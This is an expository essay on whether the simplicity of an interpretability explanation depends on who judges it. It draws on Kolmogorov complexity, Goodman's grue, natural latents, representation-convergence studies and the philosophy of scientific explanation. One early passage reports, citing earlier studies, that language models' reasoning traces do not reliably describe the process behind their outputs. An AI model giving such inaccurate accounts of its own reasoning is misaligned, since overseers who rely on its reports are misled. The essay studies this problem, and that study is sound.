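# Whether the simplicity of a model explanation depends on who or what judges it

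## What does it mean to call an explanation of a model simple?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by doing a very large amount of arithmetic. The numbers that fix this arithmetic are called weights. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights, adjusting them gradually until the network does well on a large body of examples, so nobody designs the method the network ends up using. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes its studies of model internals, says of large language models (the networks behind chatbots) that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

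Interpretability research studies how models work, and it usually produces explanations. An explanation is a description that someone can use in place of the model or one of its outputs. Some explanations are rules, such as "the medical model predicts high risk for every patient whose diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150". Others describe a circuit, which is a small part of the network that does one identifiable job, such as picking out the indirect object of a sentence. An explanation can also be a single sentence about a neuron, one of the network's elementary units, such as "this one responds to car windows". Reasoning traces, the text that language models write on their way to an answer, are another kind. So are proofs, which in this setting are chains of formal steps establishing some fact about the network, for instance that it answers correctly at least 90% of the time.

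Researchers offer all of these as simpler than the network itself. They have no agreed account of what "simpler" means.

### Why the weights are not enough

Anyone with a copy of a network already has a perfect description of it in its weights and the code that runs them. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) calculated what it would take to read the weights. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards, contains 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight. A person reading English prose at average speed, day and night, takes in about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights once would take about fourteen years. The reader would remember almost none of them, since the record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233 thousand bits.

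The same problem arises for a single output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use "straightforward explanation" to mean the complete record of every calculation a network performs on one input. This record is accurate, it follows the causal steps one by one, an experiment could refute it, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. They still reject it as a good explanation, mainly because it compresses nothing. It also treats every input separately, so a reader who has worked through one record knows little about the next.

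### Simplicity and faithfulness

The weights are a completely faithful explanation of a model, where faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. A companion paper by the same two researchers, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), distinguishes a weaker and a stronger grade of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful, the weaker grade, if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, the stronger grade, if its intermediate steps also match the values inside the network, layer by layer. A rule that reproduces every decision of a medical model could be behaviourally faithful without being explanatorily faithful, because the network may reach those decisions through different intermediate steps.

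An explanation can also be simple and unfaithful. Reasoning traces, for example, are in plain language and often easy to follow, yet Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude from several earlier studies that models do not reliably describe the process behind their own outputs. Lipton (2016) had already warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers who tune explanations to satisfy people may produce plausible but misleading ones, and compared these to the respectable-sounding reasons that institutions give for discriminatory hiring.

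Simplicity and faithfulness are separate properties, and an explanation cannot always have both. Suzuki and Wang proved that a short explanation cannot be completely faithful to a model that performs a complex task well. A completely faithful explanation lets a computer reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible output. If the model is good, it gives the correct output a high probability, so a few extra bits are enough to pick that output out. The explanation and those bits together form a program that produces the correct output, and they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. For a complex task, even the shortest program is long, so the explanation must be long too.

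The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang leave approximate ones to later work and concede that nobody can compute the complexity of a realistic task in practice, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how much less faithful an explanation must be to be readable. They recommend explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application instead of aiming for completeness.

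In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) handle the tension between simplicity and accuracy by letting the user set a tolerance for error and then looking for the least complex explanation within it. They also require each part of the explanation to carry enough detail for someone to reconstruct the matching part of the model. Without this requirement, one could describe every component as "a mathematical function", which is short and true but uninformative.

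### Short, usable, checkable

Even with faithfulness settled, "simple" has at least three meanings in this literature, and people slide between them.

An explanation may be short to state. That is a matter of its length in words, symbols or bits.

An explanation may be called simple because it is easy to use for prediction. This property, called simulatability, is how well someone who has the explanation can predict the model's outputs. Lipton defined it strictly, requiring that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. He wrote that most people could do this for a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) with 20 parameters, but few would claim that anyone could hold a thousand in mind at once. He concluded that no type of model is interpretable by nature, since a long enough list of rules or a deep enough decision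 tree is as opaque as a neural network.

An explanation may also be called simple because it is easy to check. For written solutions, including reasoning traces, legibility is how easily a reader can tell from the text whether the solution is correct. For a formal proof, ease of checking is measured by the work needed to verify the steps.

An explanation can be simple by one measure and not by another. A zip file is shorter than the original document, but, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, nobody would expect to understand the document better by looking at it. Their other example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that convinces a listener that a statement is true without conveying anything about why. Such a proof is easy to check but useless for predicting anything further. Similarly, a computer can verify each multiplication in the straightforward explanation of a model,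 but the whole is far too long for a person to follow and doesn't help with new inputs.

Suzuki and Wang need only the claim that shortness is necessary for understanding, and they say that it is not sufficient. They consider an apparent counterexample, the string "01" written out a million times, which is long but easy to grasp. They answer that a one-line program prints the same string, so it has a short version. This answer works, but it changes the measure of simplicity from the length of the text to the length of the shortest program that would generate it.

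This problem also arises with small, older models that are commonly called interpretable. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, compared linear models with decision trees, which reach an output through a series of yes-or-no questions. People understand a linear model because a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. They understand a small tree because it divides the possible inputs into a few regions by simple decisions, even though the effect of one input may depend heavily on the others. Räz also examined MARS, a statistical method that combines features of both and has to score its candidate models for simplicity. The score adds a penalty for using many variables to a penalty for making many splits, and no theory determines how to weigh one against the other. Räz concludes that it is hard, perhaps impossible, to assign a single degree of interpretability across models.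 He does not call the notion ill-defined, however, because one can say quite clearly what makes each particular class of model understandable.

### Three measures, and an open question

The most systematic attempt to define simplicity for explanations of neural networks is the Explanatory Virtues Framework, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out in *Evaluating Explanations*. They were responding to a case in which two research teams analysed the same algorithmic task and reached explanations that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. To help choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi collected "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They drew these from four traditions in the philosophy of science: Bayesian accounts, which work with probabilities; Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories; David Deutsch's requirement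 that a good explanation be hard to vary; and the view that explanations should appeal to general laws. The virtues include accuracy, making risky predictions, unifying many observations, succeeding on new data, and simplicity, which they rank among the three most important for deciding between explanations.

For simplicity itself they give three measures, each taking an explanation $E$ and returning a number, with lower numbers better:

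- Parsimony is the number of entities that $E$ posits.
- Conciseness, written $|E|_B$, is the description length of $E$: the number of bits needed to write it down, given a background theory $B$.
- Complexity, written $k(E)$, is the Kolmogorov complexity of $E$, the length of the shortest program that generates it.

They remark that different forms of simplicity may rank explanations differently. For example, a sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity inside a network as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Suppose one explanation uses ten entries from a dictionary of a thousand, and another uses eight from a dictionary of a million. The second is more parsimonious because it uses fewer entries. But identifying one entry takes about 10 bits in the smaller dictionary and about 20 in the larger, so the first explanation is more concise, as it takes about 100 bits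 to write down and the second about 160 (leaving aside how strongly each entry is active). Conciseness and complexity can also disagree. A table of a million digits of pi is long in any code that treats the digits as unpredictable, but its complexity is low because a short program can print it.

Users of sparse autoencoders usually measure simplicity by counting active entries, which is a parsimony measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching to description length solved three known problems with the method, including the tendency of larger dictionaries to break one feature into many needless fragments. They consider parsimony a poor measure in general, because it is often unclear what counts as one entity and because a count treats intricate and trivial entities alike. Their scoring rubric therefore gives full marks for simplicity only to methods that use conciseness or complexity.

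They do not say which of those two is right, and they say that characterising simplicity properly is "currently an open question for interpretability". This question affects more than one entry on their list. They define an explanation as hard to vary when no small edit improves its accuracy (on a logarithmic scale) minus its complexity, so anyone who applies that test must first choose a complexity measure.

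### Whose background?

The $B$ in $|E|_B$ stands for background knowledge, which is everything an explanation may assume without stating. "This neuron responds to car windows" is a six-word explanation for a reader who knows what cars and windows are. For a program that works only with the brightness of pixels, someone would first have to define a car window in terms of pixels, and the explanation would run to many pages, if it could be completed at all. The fact about the neuron is the same in both cases, but the length of the explanation depends on what the reader, whether a person or a program, already knows.

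The definition therefore already depends on a judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides whether an explanation is simple enough. If we fixed $B$ by convention, say as a published dictionary, the measure would give everyone the same number. But someone has to choose the dictionary, and it may not match any actual reader's knowledge. Kolmogorov complexity has no $B$ in its notation, but it does assume a programming language, and how much that matters is a question for the formal theory.

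Gauderis and colleagues, a group that includes Ayonrinde, returned to the open question a year later and met the same difficulty. The complexity of an explanation, they write, depends on the interpreter's "subjective frame of reference". Their proposal is to split it in two:

$$L = L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}$$

The first term is the length of a description of the model's parts and how they connect. It depends on the model and how it is divided, so a computer can work on reducing it. The second is the length of the description needed to match those parts to concepts the interpreter has, and it grows with the distance between the two. Compressing a model therefore simplifies the explanation only if the first term shrinks by more than the second grows. This may not happen, because the parts of a more compact arrangement may correspond to nothing a person recognises. Gauderis and colleagues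 can guarantee the improvement if the code used for the first term ranks models in the same order as the interpreter would. That is a reasonable aim, but nobody has written down the interpreter's ranking.

The judge of an explanation can be a person, an AI model, or an automated checker. A person is the most familiar judge, and some definitions specify which person. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), for example, equates simplicity with how easily an end user without close knowledge of AI can understand the explanation. A model judge is an AI model, usually a language model, that rates an explanation, uses it to make predictions, or verifies it. An automated checker is a fixed program that scores or verifies explanations by rule. Some checkers count bits or parts, while others verify proofs. Lean, a tool from 2013, tests mathematical arguments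 once someone has rewritten them as code, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes. Compact proofs, which are short machine-checkable guarantees about a network's performance, apply the same general idea to AI.

Each kind of judge has different background knowledge and limits. A person has everyday concepts and a small memory. A language model was trained on a great deal of text and can read quickly, while a proof checker has only the definitions and rules people have given it. Researchers often substitute one judge for another. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, treats counts of size as a common proxy and holds that only tests with people can establish whether an explanation is interpretable. Someone who wants a guarantee about a network's error rate might well prefer the proof checker.

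Do we have to name a judge before calling an explanation simple, or does some measure of simplicity hold for every judge? If we have to name one, which judge should certify an explanation, meaning declare it simple and faithful enough to rely on for a stated purpose? And what should people do when a machine rejects an explanation they find clear, or accepts one that no person can follow?

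## Is there a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the judge?

The best candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This length depends on the programming language, but a theorem limits how much the choice of language can change it. Someone who thinks simplicity does not depend on the judge can argue from this theorem that judges with different "languages" will disagree only by a fixed and usually negligible amount.

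### The invariance theorem

Take a general-purpose programming language $U$, one in which a programmer can write any computation. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ in that language is

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

where $|p|$ is the length of a program $p$ in bits and $U(p)$ is its output. The invariance theorem, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1960 and Andrey Kolmogorov found independently a few years later, concerns what happens when someone switches to another general-purpose language $V$. For any two such languages there is a constant $c$ with

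$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The proof uses an interpreter, a program written in one language that runs programs written in another. The shortest program for $x$ in $V$ has length $K_V(x)$. Putting an interpreter for $V$, written in $U$, in front of that program gives a program in $U$ that outputs $x$, so $K_U(x)$ is at most $K_V(x)$ plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with the languages swapped, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

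The interpreter's length does not depend on $x$. If $x$ has a complexity of billions of bits, an interpreter of a few thousand bits makes no noticeable difference.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, built a theory of explanation on this result. Rao treats an AI system as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function $g$ that approximates it. An "interpretability class" contains every function whose complexity is within some threshold:

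$$\mathcal{I}_k = \{g : K(g) \le k\}$$

The threshold $k$ stands for the judge's cognitive capacity. There are only $2^{k+1}-1$ programs of $k$ bits or fewer, so the class contains at most that many functions. Rao then asks how small an error the best explanation in the class can achieve, and conversely how complex an explanation must be to bring the error below a given level. Zero error requires a complexity of exactly $K(f)$, because a function that agrees with $f$ on every input is $f$. If a system's complexity exceeds $k_{\text{human}}$, the limit of human capacity, any explanation of it that a person can grasp must be wrong on at least one input. This agrees with Suzuki and Wang's theorem, and Rao concludes that regulators cannot have unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once.

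In this theory, judges differ only in capacity, so two judges with the same $k$ accept the same explanations even if they know different things. Rao relies on the invariance theorem, arguing that the effect of the language "becomes negligible for sufficiently complex functions".

### The constant matters for short explanations

That argument works when the objects are large. Even if 99.9% of the 56 billion bits in Suzuki and Wang's example network were redundant, its complexity would still be 56 million bits, and a rule of a hundred bits would be simpler than the network in any ordinary programming language.

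But researchers also have to choose between rival explanations, and the explanations worth having are short. Suppose a small network accepts or rejects whole numbers, and researchers try thirteen of them. It accepts 2, 7, 11, 13, 19 and 31, and rejects 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 18 and 20. Two rules fit all thirteen results:

- The prime rule: the network accepts prime numbers.
- The ones rule: the network accepts numbers with an odd number of ones in their binary form. (Thus 7 is 111 in binary, which has three ones, while 6 is 110, which has two.)

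The rules make different predictions about other numbers, such as 3, which is prime but has two ones in binary, and 4, which is not prime but has a single one. A researcher who has to choose a rule before testing further would normally choose the simpler one.

Now suppose two programming languages are identical except for one instruction. Language $U$ has a built-in test for primes, and language $V$ has a built-in test for an odd number of ones. Suppose also that stating either rule takes 30 bits in the language with the right instruction. In $V$, a programmer first has to define "prime" by checking that no smaller number above 1 divides the given number, and the shortest definition takes, say, 120 bits. In $U$, the programmer first has to define the test for an odd number of ones, which takes 80 bits.

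| | Bits in $U$ | Bits in $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| Prime rule | 30 | 150 |
| Ones rule | 110 | 30 |

The prime rule is simpler by 80 bits in $U$, and the ones rule is simpler by 120 bits in $V$. The invariance theorem holds in this example. Putting the missing definition in front of a program translates it between the languages, so $c$ is 120, and neither rule's length changes by more than 120 bits. The theorem limits how much each length changes, but the order can still reverse. In general, a ranking is certain to stay the same only if the two explanations differ by more than $2c$, since changing the language can lengthen one by $c$ and shorten the other by $c$. Here the difference would have to exceed 240 bits, but neither rule is longer than 150 bits.

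The constant could be far larger with real judges. For a program that handles only pixel brightness, the constant would have to include the whole definition of a car window.

Measuring simplicity by the shortest program in a standard language still requires someone to choose the language, and no program can compute $K$, the length of that shortest program, for every object. Suppose one did. We could then write a slightly longer program that goes through all strings in order, computes the complexity of each, and prints the first whose complexity is greater than the length of this new program. It would print a string that no program of its length can produce, which is a contradiction. People can compute an upper limit on $K$ by compressing the object, but the limit depends on the compression method. Rao uses limits of this kind for practical cases, for example about $|T|\log|T|$ bits for a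 decision tree with $|T|$ nodes. That formula counts the same number of bits for a question about a patient's age as for a question about some contrived combination of forty measurements, provided both are on the list of available inputs. The result therefore depends on whoever drew up the list, because the formula doesn't count the bits needed to define the concepts on it.

### Grue, and theories one word long

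Philosophers encountered this problem without using programming languages. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

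Goodman argued that whether "all emeralds are grue" is a more complicated theory than "all emeralds are green" depends on which words one starts with. The definition of "grue" mentions a date, so it seems more complicated to someone who starts with "green" and "blue". But for someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which exchanges green and blue, "green" is the complicated word: a thing is green if someone examines it before the date and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The same symmetry holds for primes and binary ones. Goodman's solution was to prefer "entrenched" words, meaning those with a long record of successful predictions in a community. On that view, the preference for "green" comes from the history of the people making the judgement.

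David Lewis gave an extreme version of this problem in his 1983 paper "New Work for a Theory of Universals". For any theory, however complex, we can introduce a predicate $F$ that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. The theory then reduces to "everything is $F$", which is as simple as a statement can be. Likewise, if "F-like" means "computes exactly what this network computes", then "the network is F-like" is a short, perfectly faithful but useless explanation. The invariance theorem doesn't solve this either, because the interpreter for a language with "F-like" as a basic word contains the entire network, which makes $c$ correspondingly large.

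Lewis proposed a way to rank theories by simplicity that would not depend on the judge. He argued that some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real similarities between things, and that we should compare theories only after stating them in terms of perfectly natural properties. But his examples, such as mass and charge, came from fundamental physics. An explanation of a neuron in those terms would be much longer than the model's weights, and it would lose the concepts, like "car window", that made the explanation useful.

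### Running time

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long a program takes to run. For example, a short program completely describes the behaviour of a machine that plays chess perfectly. The program follows every possible continuation to the end of the game and chooses the move with the best guaranteed result. By Kolmogorov's measure this explanation is extremely simple, but no person or computer could use it to predict a single opening move.

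Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, deals with this by scoring a program on its length plus the logarithm of its running time, so that each doubling of the time adds one bit. This is an improvement, but the penalty is the same for every judge, and judges work at very different speeds. Suppose a 100-bit rule and a 5,000-bit table both reproduce a network's behaviour, and the rule needs $2^{40}$ steps to give an answer while the table needs $2^{10}$. The rule scores 140 and the table 5,010, so the rule counts as much simpler. A computer that performs a billion steps a second can apply the rule in about 18 minutes. A person who performs one step a second would need about 35,000 years, but could get an answer from the table in 17 minutes.

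We could instead give each judge a time limit and look for the shortest program that finishes within it. If each has an hour, the shortest explanation is the rule for the computer and the table for the person. The two judges might rank the explanations differently even if they know the same things.

*In defense of epicycles* (2022), by the psychologist Endress, similarly argues that any psychologically viable notion of simplicity has to take account of the computational machinery people have evolved, both for learning something and for using it afterwards.

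### Putting the judge into the definition

The obvious repair is to make the judge part of the measure. Let $J$ be everything a judge already knows, and let $K(A \mid J)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces explanation $A$ when the program can consult $J$ for free. Then

$$A \text{ is simpler than } B \text{ for } J \quad\text{if}\quad K(A \mid J) < K(B \mid J).$$

This is close to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conciseness measure, but it replaces their background theory $B$ with an actual judge's background. When speed matters, we can add the judge's time limit.

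In the number example, a judge who knows about primes but has never thought about binary ones will find the prime rule simpler, and a judge with the opposite background will find the ones rule simpler. A judge who knows both concepts will find the two rules about equally simple. Simplicity then gives no reason to prefer either rule, so it makes sense to test the network on 3.

On this definition, simplicity is relative to a judge but is not a matter of opinion. Once $J$ and the time limit are fixed, whether one explanation is shorter than another is a fact that the judge can get wrong. The programming language can still affect the result by up to a constant, but the constant is smaller because $J$ now contains the definitions that made up most of the difference between $U$ and $V$. Rao proposes a partly similar approach for policy, in which regulators set the acceptable type of explanation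 and the limit on its complexity separately for each purpose, since an auditor may need a different explanation from an end user.

The definition is easy to apply to a proof checker, because anyone can read its library, but hard to apply to a person, because nobody can write down a person's background knowledge.

One measure proposed in an online discussion explicitly depends on a human prior. In his December 2022 essay *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, Evan Hubinger argued that researchers should commit to specific guesses about the inner workings of AI systems, even though the truth is probably weirder than any of them. One commenter objected that biological systems and neural networks had both turned out to have a lot of fairly simple inner structure. A second commenter, who had not found this in their own interpretability research, asked what "simple" meant and offered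 what they called a half-baked answer. They suggested that calling a network simple is a claim about how many bits "in the human prior" it takes to explain a given amount of performance "in the NN prior".

A prior is an assignment of probabilities before seeing the evidence. It works as a code, because an efficient code gives short descriptions to probable things, so the human prior serves as $J$. The commenter's example was a network with 100 billion weights that predicts text with a loss (a measure of prediction error) of 2 nats. Suppose a 300-kilobyte manual, written for people, explains how the network reaches a loss of 2.5 nats. The manual is 2.4 million bits long, while the weights take up 800 billion at 8 bits each, so most of the performance would have an explanation over 300,000 times shorter than the network. Nobody has written such a manual for a large model. The commenter expected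 people to need more bits wherever a network relies on things that fit badly with human concepts.

Calling a network "simple" can mean that it has a compact inner structure or that people could describe this structure briefly. The proposal is useful because it separates these two claims. Even the commenter who found networks simple said that their structure often doesn't match what researchers had guessed.

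### Do capable learners end up with the same concepts?

A better reply for the absolutist than the invariance theorem is that all capable learners may arrive at roughly the same concepts. Languages with "grue" or "F-like" as basic words are possible, but perhaps no successful learner ends up using one. If capable learners do share most of their concepts, their backgrounds will be similar, translations between their languages will be short, and they will mostly rank explanations in the same order. One version of this idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world leads learners to certain concepts.

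In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when such agreement is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they can observe but may use different hidden variables to explain it. Each agent's hidden variable must account for all the dependence between different parts of the observations, a condition called mediation. Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he has chosen, if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy, meaning that each part of the observations is enough to determine it.

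Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can determine the temperature from either of two well-separated portions of the gas alone (redundancy), and once we know it, the details of one portion give no further information about the other (mediation). They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because Bob is free to use the complete state of one portion as his variable. Alice's variable can be a function of his only if it can be recovered from that portion alone, and the same is true for the other portion. They also prove a version of the result for variables that meet the conditions only approximately.

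This result supports the absolutist and explains how different minds can share a concept without agreeing on it beforehand. It has limits, some of which Wentworth and Lorell point out. Natural latents don't always exist. The agents must already agree on their predictions and on how to divide up the observations, which a person and a much more capable model may not do. The theorem also guarantees only that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's, not that the function is short to write down or quick to compute. A judge who thinks in terms of individual molecules has enough information to work out the temperature, but would still find "the gas is at 20 degrees" laborious to state.

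Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that actual networks do converge. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that as networks become more capable, their internal representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. A representation here is the list of numbers a network computes for an input. One common test uses a set of images with captions. For each image, it finds the ten other images that a vision model represents most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represents most similarly to that image's caption. It then counts how many of those ten captions belong to those ten images.

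The evidence for convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks get higher scores on many measures even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks raise the score expected by chance, and deeper ones give researchers more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Agreement about which items are neighbours survived, but not agreement about how far apart those neighbours are. They called this weaker form of convergence the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

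*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that some relations across the whole space converge, and so disputes the idea that only neighbourhoods do. It also reports that convergence weakens as the test demands closer agreement about distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by the set of similarity criteria they satisfy, instead of looking for a single answer. That is a reasonable way to organise the findings, but the absolutist still has to say which criteria matter.

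Earlier in 2026, Koepke and colleagues found that the link between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models did not extend to recent model families. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and traced much of the problem to the captions. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation between agreement with a vision model and scores on a test of general knowledge was 0.46. With detailed captions written by people it was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on a test of mathematical reasoning. On good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models shared a little over three neighbours in ten, compared with about one in a hundred by chance. Pairs of models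 trained on the same kind of data shared about five in ten.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides the most helpful result for the absolutist because it concerns translation directly. For each word a language model can produce, its method finds the direction of internal activity that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. It does the same for each category in an image classifier. A single rotation approximately maps one model's directions onto another's, including those for words not used to fit the rotation. If $c$ is small, we would expect one fixed translation to cover new concepts in this way. But the method starts from words and categories that people chose, so it can't detect concepts that people have no word for.

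*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), the most sceptical of the recent studies, examined models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and found that they converged mainly in the stages where they process their input, before they settle on an answer. The convergence was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. Untrained networks were more alike than trained ones, with similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively, which suggests that part of the resemblance comes from the networks' shared design and not from anything they learned about the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that, without an independent account of what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared grasp of reality. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence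 for convergence overwhelming, but concedes that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

Overall, the studies support a partial convergence, strongest for everyday things that people can see and name. They give some support to the claim that all capable judges would rank explanations about car windows in the same order, but much less to the same claim about explanations of a model's mathematical reasoning.

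Most of these studies also compare models with other models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Part of its argument is that one can list all finite descriptions one after another, but no list can contain all the possible properties of an idealised network's internal state, so some properties have no finite description. This doesn't show that trained models use any such property, and the paper says only experiments can settle the question. Either way, as the paper points out, two models trained separately could arrive at the same distinction without its matching any human concept. An explanation that relied on that distinction would be short for both models and very long for a person, if anyone could state it at all.

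## Is an explanation always an explanation to someone?

Philosophers of science were arguing about whether explanations need an audience long before anyone tried to explain a neural network. They mainly debated explanation and understanding, and discussed simplicity only in passing. But their debate helps to test the argument that simplicity must depend on the judge because understanding does.

### Arguments, answers and skills

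Carl Hempel, who began the modern debate with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, held that an explanation is an argument. Its premises must be true and testable, include a general law, and either imply the thing to be explained or make it probable. For example, a pendulum's length of 100 centimetres, together with the law relating length to period, explains why it takes two seconds to complete a swing. As Hu (2021) recounts in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, Hempel compared explanations with mathematical proofs, which are valid whether or not a given person can follow them. He agreed that explaining something to a person means making it intelligible to that person, but he also wanted a notion of explanation that didn't depend on any person, as logicians already had for proof.

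Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, and the chapter that follows it in his book *The Scientific Image*, replied that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the words of a question don't settle what someone is asking. He represented a question by three things:

$$Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$$

Here $P_k$ is the fact the questioner asks about, $X$ is the set of alternatives they have in mind, and $R$ is the kind of reason they want. In one of his examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. On an ordinary evening, a good answer is that they are expecting company. If they are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, he wants to hear that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb through it. The alternatives can differ too. A doctor may ask why a medical model flagged this patient and not the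 one in the next bed, while an engineer may ask why it flagged this patient when last month's version did not.

Van Fraassen also rejected the idea that an all-knowing being would have the complete explanation, of which people get only a part. Such a being would have the information to answer any question, but it would have no question to answer unless it had particular interests.

Peter Achinstein (1985), in *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, thought that van Fraassen's theory was not really pragmatic, because it did not make explanation depend on people and contexts in the way van Fraassen supposed. One can see grounds for this complaint, since it no longer matters who is asking once someone has filled in $P_k$, $X$, $R$ and the accepted background knowledge. Achinstein's own theory treats explaining as an act that a speaker performs, like warning or promising. He argued that whether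 an explanation is good depends on context in a strong sense, and supported this with Ernest Rutherford's 1911 explanation of his scattering experiments.

In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2003) focused on understanding rather than explanation, and thought it required an intelligible theory. De Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, gives their test: a theory $T$ is intelligible to scientists in a context if "they can recognize the qualitatively characteristic consequences of T without performing exact calculations". Someone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure. Whether a theory is intelligible to scientists depends on their skills and can change over time.

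For understanding, de Regt requires an explanation to be not only intelligible but also consistent and empirically adequate, meaning that it fits the observations. These two further requirements are meant to be the same for everyone, but a reviewer of the book points out that de Regt lets scientists differ in how they rank and apply them, and worries that a just-so story could meet them. A stricter version of the account would set how closely an explanation must fit the observations before anyone asks whether it is intelligible.

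The test carries over to neural networks quite easily. An explanation passes it for a particular person if they can roughly predict, without doing the network's arithmetic, how the network will respond to a new kind of input. This is a looser form of simulatability than Lipton's.

### Explaining networks with and without an audience

Andrés Páez brought the pragmatic side of this debate to AI in a 2019 paper, *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. As Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) report in *What is Interpretability?*, he argued that traditional kinds of explanation are impossible for opaque systems and that researchers should aim for understanding instead. People might gain that understanding from a simpler model that approximates the network, or from methods that account for a single decision. Páez was willing to relax the requirement that explanations be true because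 he thought it was impossible to meet for many machine learning models.

Erasmus and his co-authors disagree that traditional explanations are impossible. Their main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue. An explanation of one classification in Hempel's style would list the numbers that encode the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. The classification follows from this list by deduction. Hardly anyone could take in the whole list, but the argument is still a deduction however many premises it has. They conclude that complexity can prevent people from understanding an explanation without preventing it from being an explanation. People who ask for explainable AI usually want what Erasmus and his co-authors call an interpretation, which starts from one explanation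 and produces another that is easier to understand.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "explanation". Neither side thinks that a patient or a radiologist would learn much from a list of weights.

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to recover a network's internal steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require its explanations to be "ontic", which means they must refer to real entities in the network. They contrast these with "epistemic" explanations, which may use idealisations that match nothing in the network as long as they help someone understand or predict it. One of their examples of a non-ontic explanation relies on the "efficiency" of circuits, a measure its proposers hypothesised.

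Erasmus and his co-authors attribute to the philosopher Carl Craver a stronger ontic view, on which the mechanism itself is the explanation, needs no audience, and is neither good nor bad. They object that every existing network would then already have an explanation, which doesn't help the people asking for one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi avoid this problem because they also want explanations to be compressed and understandable. They say outright that the best explanation is relative to the interpreter, depending on the concepts the interpreter starts with and what the interpreter wants to do. Someone who needs a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. They cite Dmitry Vaintrob's saying that people can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision". Their two demands are compatible because the network determines which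 entities an explanation may mention, and the interpreter's concepts and purposes determine which of the permitted explanations is best.

### Could simplicity stay fixed while understanding varies?

Everyone in this debate, including Hempel, accepts that understanding varies from person to person. It doesn't follow that simplicity varies too. A suitcase weighs the same whoever tries to lift it, and an explanation might likewise have a fixed complexity even if only some people can understand it.

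Several of these accounts fit that view. Erasmus and colleagues treat complexity as a property of the explanation, but they hold that understanding also depends on the reader. De Regt lists simplicity, scope and visualisability among the qualities of a theory, and scientists differ in how much they value each. Rao's theory, in which judges differ only in capacity, is a mathematical version of the same view.

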